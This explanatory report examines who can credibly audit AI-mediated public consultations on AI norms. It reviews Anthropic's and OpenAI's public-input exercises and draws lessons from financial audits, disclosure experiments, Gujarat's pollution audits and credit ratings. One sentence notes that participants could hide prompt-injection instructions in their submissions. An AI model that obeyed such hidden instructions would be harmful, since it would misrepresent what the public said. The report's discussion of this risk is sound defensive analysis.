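# Who can credibly audit AI-mediated public consultations on AI norms

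## What is being audited, and who has a stake in the result?

Governments have long asked the public to comment on their plans, and companies that build AI systems have recently begun to ask people what rules those systems should follow. When thousands of people reply in their own words, language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly do much of the reading. Canada's government used such models in its national AI strategy consultation, and the British government has built a tool called Consult for similar work.

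In an AI-mediated consultation, a language model sorts, summarises or predicts the public's views for a decision-maker. The sponsor is the government or company that runs the consultation and uses its result. An auditor is a person or body that checks the consultation against stated criteria and reports a verdict. Sponsors need an auditor because almost nobody who relies on the result sees the replies. A minister reads a few pages of summary and a participant knows only what she wrote, so neither can tell if the summary leaves out a sizeable body of opinion.

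The model is only one of the things that can go wrong. People make choices at every stage, starting well before any software runs.

### One consultation from start to finish

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written statement of how the model should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to find out what the public would write instead. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in unusual detail in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They ran it themselves, but they are candid about it and list many of their own "subjective decision points".

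Participants read an invitation to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). That wording already limits the answers, since someone who thinks that legislators should write the rules, or that the chatbot should not exist, has no obvious place to say so. The team also supplied 21 example statements, seven of them modelled on Anthropic's own constitution. These evidently steered what people thought they could ask for, because in pilots without examples people got confused and proposed things outside the scope. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples changed the outcome much, since there were 275 statements by the end, and they may be right.

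A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. Race was not among the criteria because the team relied on the categories the company tracked. The team also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They reasoned that the filter would not bias the sample too badly, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter still risked excluding the other 42% from a vote on how chatbots should behave.

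Participants then used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution cannot by itself give a chatbot the means to report anything. That is a fair technical reason, but the public's constitution therefore omits something a member of the public asked for.

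Software then divided the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that would agree with it and multiplying the two shares. If 90% of the larger group and half of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although about three-quarters of all participants are in favour. This protects a minority from a simple majority only if the software has identified it as a group, not if its members are scattered across both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper in legal theory, still classes the process as a kind of majority rule.

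The team also had to decide how many statements to keep. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the public's top 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They wanted two documents of similar size so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair. But the median statement scored 0.70, so a slightly lower cut-off might have let in many more. Two people split the statements into ideas by hand, and the team merged those that overlapped.

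Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The "public" model showed less social bias than the other and did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, though Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. They published the anonymised data and their code, so an outsider can redo the scoring with a different cut-off. The reported sizes of the two opinion groups, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 people in the sample. An auditor would ask about this discrepancy, which may have an innocent explanation.

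In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them (Nolan, 2026), and it treats this new constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The 2023 exercise was also barely AI-mediated, because statistical software and people did the work that a language model would probably do today.

### Later exercises give the model more to do

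*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI used a model to compare public preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen. They ranked four candidate answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. A model called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec. But OpenAI acknowledges that the Ranker had earlier training on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec, which weakens the conclusion.

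Where the crowd and the Ranker differed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Ranker closer to the crowd. In the other, a researcher wrote proposals after reading the responses, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. Internal reviewers then adopted some changes, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI released the dataset but did not check the final proposals with the participants, which it lists as a limitation.

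In Anthropic's most recent large exercise, Claude did the interviewing as well. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (published in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*) explains that Claude also classified the answers and chose representative quotes, while a small research team analysed the results and reviewed the quotes for identifying details. The sample included only people who already had Claude accounts, and the classifier allowed each person one main hope but several worries. "Professional excellence" was the most common main hope, at 18.8%, ahead of two others at about 14%, but counting several hopes per person could have changed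 the order. The questions concerned hopes and fears more than specific rules, so the exercise was closer to user research than to a consultation on norms. Still, Anthropic writes that the findings "help shape how we build Claude" and that it shares them with policymakers.

### Summarising what people said, predicting what they would say

Summarisation means condensing what participants said. Extrapolation means predicting what people would say about a question they were not asked, or what people who were not asked would say. There is no sharp line between the two. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes researchers using models to summarise, to aggregate opinion, to represent individuals by predicting their judgments, and to facilitate discussion. Some of the aggregation projects also relied on prediction. OpenAI's exercise involved extrapolation, though little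 attention was drawn to it. Participants ranked answers to particular prompts, and the company inferred which general rules they would want.

An auditor can check a summary against the submissions it is based on, but may have nothing to check a predicted answer against, because the person never gave one.

The clearest example is *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023). Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, normally begins with a fixed list of options, but here a language model writes them. The model generates statements that a given set of participants should like, and it predicts how highly any one participant would rate any statement. Suppose 100 people need a list of five statements, each standing for 20 of them. The process finds a statement that the model predicts 20 people will rate highly, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings,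 and repeats with whoever is left. If the model did both tasks perfectly, there would provably be no group of 20 who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level.

The team tested the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a research survey on abortion policy, not in a live consultation. Each of 100 US residents had rated five example statements. The team hid one rating at a time (a "held-out" answer) and had the model predict it. The average error was 0.93 on a seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

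The 100 people never saw the statements that the model went on to write, so Fish and colleagues recruited another 100. Of these, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is good evidence that the list suits the population, but it doesn't test the predictions about the first 100, because different people did the rating. By comparison, when the team asked GPT-4o for five statements in one go, 78 people were just as satisfied.

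In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show how much prediction errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be off by up to β points, and the model's statements can fall short of the best available by up to δ points, the guarantee loosens by 2β + δ points. With β = 1 and δ = 0, a group could be two points worse off than under another statement and the guarantee would still hold. They also prove that no method using predictions this inaccurate can give a stronger guarantee.

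Their experiments, on drug reviews and a Polis discussion about a city in Kentucky, illustrate the checking problem. Asking the people concerned to rate the results was "infeasible", so the experiments instead used a second GPT-4o predictor with different instructions. The two predictors agreed rather poorly. Two good predictors of the same people's opinions should agree, so at least one was probably not very good, although the disagreement can also be read as a sign that the second check was independent of the first.

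Audits can rest on extrapolation as well. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audits the choice of questions for expert panels in online deliberations. It estimates how much a participant would value a question from its similarity to the one she proposed. The similarity measure is good at spotting duplicate questions on the website Quora, but only the participant can say whether she would be content to hear a similar question in place of her own.

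An auditor of extrapolation must therefore use held-out answers, if the participants gave enough of them, or contact people again. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose contacting participants again and having them vote on both the model's statements and those written by other participants. The sponsor adopts the model's list only if the votes reveal no group with a justified complaint. This costs money, and an outside auditor will usually need the sponsor to provide a way to reach the participants.

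### Who gains from a particular result

The sponsor has the most at stake. A company would rather hear that the public likes its current rules than that it must rewrite them, and a government that has promised to promote AI would rather report enthusiasm. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. Any firm that sells AI has a commercial reason to want milder results from its own consultation. Firms also have political interests. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that the two companies' public calls for caution might increase their political influence and their appeal to investors.

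A sponsor with a stake in the result does not always get a convenient answer. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a conventional survey of 51,993 Americans from the polling firm YouGov and published the finding that only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trust independent experts to do so. In the same announcement, Anthropic promoted its own policy proposals as relevant to the findings. A sponsor can also benefit from asking the public, whatever the answer. Lazar and Manuali mention this possibility, under the charge of "democracy-washing", but set it aside. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, which would remove the sponsor's interest. If such an assembly used a model to summarize its discussions, someone would still need to check the model.

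The model supplier wants its product to look reliable, and when the consultation is about AI policy, it also has an interest in what the public says. In the company exercises above, the supplier was also the sponsor. When a government buys a commercial model to analyze views on regulation, the two roles are separate, but the supplier still has that interest. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, the head of the AI company Cohere described the wider dispute as being over who writes the rules and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

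Platform vendors want a process that looks representative because it helps them win the next client. Even the makers of free, open software such as Polis have a reputation to protect. Organised groups such as trade associations, unions and campaigns gain if their members' submissions count heavily. They can send many similar replies. If a model reads the submissions, they can also try prompt injection, a newer tactic that Fish and colleagues warn about, in which a participant hides instructions to the model inside a submission.

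Participants want the summary to include their own views, so their interests differ. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A summary that gives both opinions equal space pleases the tenth person but misleads the reader, while a strict majority rule would leave that person's opinion out. An auditor needs to decide which of these counts as an error before looking at the summary.

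### Who does the checking, and whether anyone must

The simplest arrangement is an internal check, in which the people who ran the consultation review their own work. OpenAI's published list of limitations is one example. Insiders know where the awkward decisions were and can see data that nobody else has, but they also have reason to think well of their own choices.

A sponsor can instead hire a contractor to do the audit. The contractor brings an outside perspective, but it works to the sponsor's brief and reports to the sponsor, which may keep the power to edit or withhold the report. If the contractor also recruited the participants or supplied the platform, it would be auditing its own work. YouGov did the fieldwork for Anthropic's survey, so it could not serve as an outside auditor of that survey.

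A third-party auditor neither ran the consultation nor uses its result. An auditor paid by the sponsor can still meet this definition, though the payment gives outsiders reason for doubt. Access to the data is a more immediate obstacle. Anyone can download the data from Anthropic's 2023 exercise and OpenAI's 2025 one. For its AI-led interviews, Anthropic says it may share participants' data with selected outside researchers or journalists, which lets the sponsor choose who can check the results.

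No law or recognised standard appears to require a third-party audit of an AI-mediated consultation today, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, April 2026) states that no formal framework exists for auditing whether AI summaries faithfully represent the people consulted. The paper's claim is about methods, not statutes, and some country's general rules on consultation or on government use of algorithms might apply in a particular case. The outside scrutiny that AI companies have proposed concerns the safety of their models. The Straits Times reported that the standards body OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing in September 2026 grew out of a proposal to test powerful models before release, and Anthropic has called for mandatory independent safety testing of such models. Neither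 proposal, as described, would have anyone check a company's account of what the public told it.

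## What makes an auditor independent and its verdict credible?

No rule requires a sponsor to commission an audit, so nobody has had to define a good one. Financial auditing, which US law has required of listed companies since the 1930s, is the obvious model. Most of what researchers know about trustworthy auditors comes from financial auditing or from laboratory experiments on advice. Applying these findings to consultations means arguing by analogy, and the analogy is loose in places.

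Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name two definitions of audit quality as the most cited, and the older one is more useful here. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, took it to be the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it:

quality = (chance of finding a fault) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

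Suppose, for illustration, that a summary leaves out an objection raised by a tenth of the participants. A leading specialist in language models has an 80% chance of noticing the omission, but depends on the sponsor for work and would report it only half the time. The chance that the specialist both notices and reports it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A less expert auditor with little to lose by reporting has a 60% chance of noticing and a 90% chance of reporting what it notices, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. To match that, the specialist would have to report 67.5% of the omissions it noticed. Independence doesn't always make up for less expertise, though. If the less expert auditor noticed only 40% of such omissions, its chance would fall to 0.36, below the specialist's 0.40.

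The formula has no term for false alarms, so an auditor who objected to every summary would score a perfect 1. This is a bigger problem for consultations than for company accounts, because consultations have no agreed rulebook to show that an objection is baseless. DeAngelo also defined the probability as the market judges it, so an honest auditor whom nobody believes scores badly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, similarly asks whether a "reasonable investor" who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor incapable of impartial judgment. For a consultation, the equivalent of that investor might be a reasonable participant whose side lost.

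An auditor of a consultation therefore has to pass six tests:

- Competence: can it tell a fair summary from a slanted one? This takes some knowledge of language models, of survey methods and of the policy in question.
- Access: can it see what participants wrote and what the sponsor did with it?
- Freedom from financial and career pressure: would the auditor, or the person doing the work, lose income, data or a future job by reporting a fault?
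- No self-review: did it help to design, build or run the consultation?
- Editorial control: does the auditor decide what the report says and whether it comes out?
- A consequence: does anything happen to the sponsor when the auditor finds a fault, or to the auditor when it misses one?

An auditor's competence and access determine how likely it is to find a fault. Pressure, reviewing its own work and editorial control over its report mostly affect how likely it is to report the fault, though they can also affect what it notices.

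### When silence pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault, and reporting it would lose the auditor $300,000 of expected future work from the sponsor. If it keeps quiet and somebody else exposes the fault, it loses $1,000,000 in damages and reputation. (These figures are invented too.) With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected penalty for silence is $200,000, so the auditor is financially better off keeping quiet. With a 40% chance, the expected penalty is $400,000, so it is better off reporting. At 30%, the expected losses are equal.

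Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) provide one real figure to compare with these. They found that the SEC charged the auditor who had signed off the accounts in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresentation, or 17%. They point out that this may not be too low, because auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case. An auditor who is tempted to keep quiet can also hope that the misrepresentation never comes to light, but shareholders can sue even when the SEC does nothing.

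Even at 40%, some auditors would probably take the gamble. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) draws on research showing that people tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain smaller one. Moore and colleagues found the research inconclusive on whether big audit firms are more careful, though such firms have more clients to lose in a scandal. Even if a firm could easily survive losing a client, the loss may damage the career of the partner in charge of that account.

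If the sponsor of a consultation keeps the replies private, hardly anyone could show that the auditor missed something, so the chance of exposure may be close to zero. Publishing anonymised data, as Anthropic did after its 2023 exercise, puts pressure on the auditor as well as the sponsor.

### Capture without bribery

Moore and colleagues think most auditors don't make this sort of calculation. They argue that deliberate corruption is the exception and that auditors usually drift towards the client's view without noticing, which they call "moral seduction".

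The drift starts with repeat business, because clients choose their auditors and are more likely to switch after a critical report. Some audit firms also charge a low price for the audit in the hope of selling other services later. By 1999, services other than auditing brought the major US accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. Moore and colleagues cite studies on both sides of whether these fees biased the audits. They also concede that the evidence on hiring and firing is indirect, though later experiments on who pays the auditor have tested this more directly.

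An unpaid auditor can still have reason to please a consultation's sponsor, because the sponsor holds the replies and can decline to share them next year. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of advanced AI models, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) warn that whoever controls access has "de-facto veto power" over the scrutiny.

Auditors' personal ties to a client can also compromise their independence. Staff moved between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Moore and colleagues cite research in which even a superficial affiliation with one side led people to read ambiguous information in that side's favour, and several studies in which auditors became less independent the longer they worked with a client. Consultations on AI norms are exposed to this problem because many of the people who understand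 language models well have worked for the companies that build them, or would like to. They may also share those companies' views on which public worries are serious and which are confused, and a summary depends heavily on that judgment.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people in this position know that they are slanting their judgments. Affiliation with an interested party swayed people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they seem to have believed what they said. In DeAngelo's formula, this bias lowers the chance that an auditor finds the fault in the first place. A penalty for concealment does little to deter an auditor who thinks there is nothing to conceal, although it might make the auditor look harder.

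People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor asked only whether a finished summary is acceptable is in that position. It would be safer for the auditor to read a sample of the replies and write its own summary before seeing the sponsor's.

Moore and colleagues describe how small concessions could build up over four years. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, it overlooks something slightly worse, because objecting would cast doubt on its earlier decision. In the third, it approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up violations together. This is a hypothesis about cases like Enron. The same could happen in an annual consultation, beginning with a summary that folds "ban it" into "concerns about regulation". The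 hypothesis also explains why self-review is a separate test from money, since an auditor who helped write the prompts would have to admit its own mistake to report a fault in them.

Nelson, a critic of this diagnosis, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. More recent evidence gives Nelson's side some support. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, judge the accuracy of US audit opinions "extraordinarily high", despite a 46% deficiency rate in official inspections, and put the market value lost around major corrections to accounts at about 0.025% of the annual average. But the loss figure counts only errors that came to light. US auditors also now work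 under inspectors, courts and detailed accounting standards. Their record can't show how they would behave without these, and an auditor of a consultation has none of them.

### Does it help to declare the conflict?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose who pays the auditor so that readers can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisors examined the jars closely and gave the estimators a suggested value for each. One group of advisors earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. Two other groups earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimator saw a printed note disclosing this.

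Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the figures for 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisors exaggerated more when the note disclosed their conflict. Estimators allowed for the conflict, but not nearly enough. Their guesses had the largest errors, although the average was almost correct because high and low guesses cancelled out. One explanation is that advisors expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. Another is "moral licensing", in which advisors feel that misleading an estimator is fair once she has been warned.

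The experiment was flawed because students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. This is probably why the hidden conflict did no visible harm to accuracy. Cain and colleagues ran a second study with house prices, where people had more to base their estimates on. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed. It also describes an experiment in which advisors gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. Of those who received the bad advice, 52% followed it when the conflict was not disclosed and 81% when it was. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt awkward about rejecting it because that might look like an accusation. The effect was much weaker when an outside source disclosed the conflict.

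The most important qualification is that disclosure can reduce bias when advisors are able to avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first reproduced the harmful effect with a dot-counting task, then let advisors choose between a payment scheme with a conflict and one without. The share who took the conflicted scheme was 63% when they would not have to disclose their choice and 33% when they would, and the average bias in their advice fell from 62 dots to 8. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, adds that disclosure can reduce bias where advisors believe the client comes first, and increase it where they believe self-interest does. Students playing advisors have no professional code to be reminded of, so the coin-jar result may overstate the harm among professionals.

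Results outside the laboratory are mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later paper on the same question, cites evidence that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, but that a 2012 federal law barely changed average payments from drug companies and led to larger payments to fewer doctors.

None of these experiments involved an auditor of a consultation, but they suggest that candidates should declare their ties before the appointment, when those with a conflict can still withdraw or give up the tie. Disclosing funding only in the finished report is too late for that. And if every available auditor depends on the sponsor, declaring it won't protect anyone.

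### What the auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the system's internal workings. White-box access gives full access to them, including the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

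An auditor of a consultation needs the outside-the-box kind most, because the question is what happened to one particular set of replies.

| Material | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Raw responses, including those that moderators removed | Views that the summary omits or plays down |
| Prompts and settings | Instructions that steered the model towards some themes |
| Exact model version and a log of its outputs | Whether the published text is what the model produced, and whether another version would have differed |
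| Discarded drafts | Whether the sponsor kept the most convenient of several summaries |
| A way to recontact participants | Whether people recognise their views in a summary or agree with a prediction about them |

Auditors need to see discarded drafts because a model can write a different summary each time it runs. Suppose an awkward objection appears in 70% of drafts. A sponsor who generates ten will on average get three without it, and has a 97% chance of getting at least one, which it can publish unedited. An outsider who queries the same model will find that it usually mentions the objection and will correctly conclude that the model works well. The problem is how the sponsor chose among the drafts, and querying the model can't reveal that.

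Casper and colleagues give more general reasons for distrusting black-box tests. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. The auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately, which in a consultation might be the filter for duplicates, the sorting into themes and the final write-up. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. The paper argues for white-box access mainly as a way to find hidden weaknesses and dangerous abilities in a model, which seems less pressing here.

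Handing over raw replies raises privacy concerns, because people may have described their health or criticised their employer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies' safety practices, suggests letting part of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. That could work for consultations too, provided the agreement protects participants' identities but leaves the auditor free to disclose its conclusions. If the auditor is to recontact participants, the sponsor has to ask for their consent and keep their contact details before it anonymises the replies.

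Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state its level of assurance, meaning how far the auditor relied on the company's word. Current practice falls far short of this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, some written by the developers and some by outsiders. Thirteen had no information on the evaluators' access and resources, and 17 had none on how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

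### Who can change the report, and what follows from it

An auditor can find a fault and want to report it, yet still fail to do so. Arthur Andersen had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but according to Moore and colleagues, the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

Sponsors need some say before publication, if only because auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would give the company a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. The two can be hard to tell apart, and evaluators' editorial control came into dispute in 2026. One safeguard would be to publish the sponsor's requested changes alongside the auditor's replies, so that readers can see whether any of those changes altered the verdict.

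It is harder to ensure that a critical audit has consequences. A company that misstates its accounts may have to correct them publicly and may be sued by its shareholders, but when a government publishes a slanted summary of a consultation, it may already have made its decision by the time the audit appears. The sponsor of a consultation could promise in advance to wait for the audit before deciding, and then either correct the summary or explain publicly why it won't. Without that promise, the only penalty for a slanted summary is embarrassment if people read the audit.

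## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A sponsor that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a different one next time. Researchers have measured how much this matters in pollution control, credit ratings and laboratory markets, but none of their evidence comes from a consultation.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed this arrangement for some plants.

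The old system already had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

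The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, which the researchers called "backchecks".
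- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the limit, but the backchecks found 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

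Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of this reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

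The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They think each part depended on the others. With random assignment but a low fee, auditors would still skip readings. With a higher fee but no backchecks, they could skip readings and keep the extra money, and with backchecks alone, they would still want the plant to rehire them. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

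Gujarat therefore does not prove that pooled funding works by itself. The researchers also raised the money for the fund, so they did not test a pool that the plants paid into. The old system was so corrupt that it left unusual room for improvement. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat's regulator was convinced and adopted the approach across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither they nor the officials have a say in the matching, and plants pay a fixed cost, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. That account was published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

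### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978.

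Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards, the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings. S&P also became more generous only with bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise was modest, about a fifth of one rating category, but enough to save the issuer some $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

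The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. Investors also have a stake in ratings, since someone who already owns a bond would like it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards their clients' positions, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors curbs the bias.

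A cruder problem arose before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks bundled loans into securities and asked agencies to grade them. According to Scholl’s *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, if someone at one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. This practice, called rating shopping, can distort the published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose that three honest auditors each have an independent, even chance of approving a borderline summary. A sponsor that must use the one it hires gets approval half the time. If it can consult all three and publish the most favorable verdict, it gets approval 87.5% of the time.

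The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. But agencies can put securities in the right order and still rate nearly all of them too highly. Defenders of this model also argue that no single fee is worth an agency's reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* contrasts this argument with several papers that found the payment model did affect ratings, including the one on S&P.

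### Letting investors choose

Company audits have a similar problem. CFA Institute's *Who Is the Auditor’s Client?* (2014) argues that managers negotiate and pay the audit fee although the money ultimately comes from investors. It notes that EY, one of the largest audit firms, did not mention investors in its 2013 earnings announcement.

Laboratory markets let researchers change who hires the auditor while keeping everything else the same. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* outlines the usual version, in which some participants play managers who produce and sell assets, others play buyers, and the managers hire auditors to verify the asset values they report. In *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) instead gave investors the power to hire and fire auditors, who then compromised their independence less often.

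*Realigning Auditors' Accountability* describes a later experiment of the same kind, with an arrangement closer to what a consultation could manage. An independent third party hired auditors at random and explicitly told them that they were working for the investors. Audit quality rose significantly, and it rose further when the third party took auditors' past accuracy into account. At least in the laboratory, then, hiring auditors at random and telling them whom they worked for helped even without a reward for accuracy. However, the experimenters knew what each asset was really worth, an advantage that an auditor of a consultation lacks.

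### What changed after Enron

Arthur Andersen, which had also sold Enron other services, lost its own clients after Enron collapsed. That should frighten any auditor, but Scholl argues that governments have since avoided killing off large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, got away with a fine of $745,000. In 2002, the US Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left companies paying their auditors but tried to weaken managers' hold over them. (It also created a body to inspect audit firms.)

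The act restricted the consulting work that a firm could sell to a company it audited. Such work had grown by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, while auditing had grown by 9%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. The evidence that these fees biased audits is mixed. In *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality*, Brown, Falaschetti and Orlando (2008) observed that scholarly research had not supported the popular belief that more independent auditors meant better accounts, and looked for effects that earlier studies might have missed. In a consultation, the no-self-review test would already exclude a firm that sold the sponsor the software for sorting replies.

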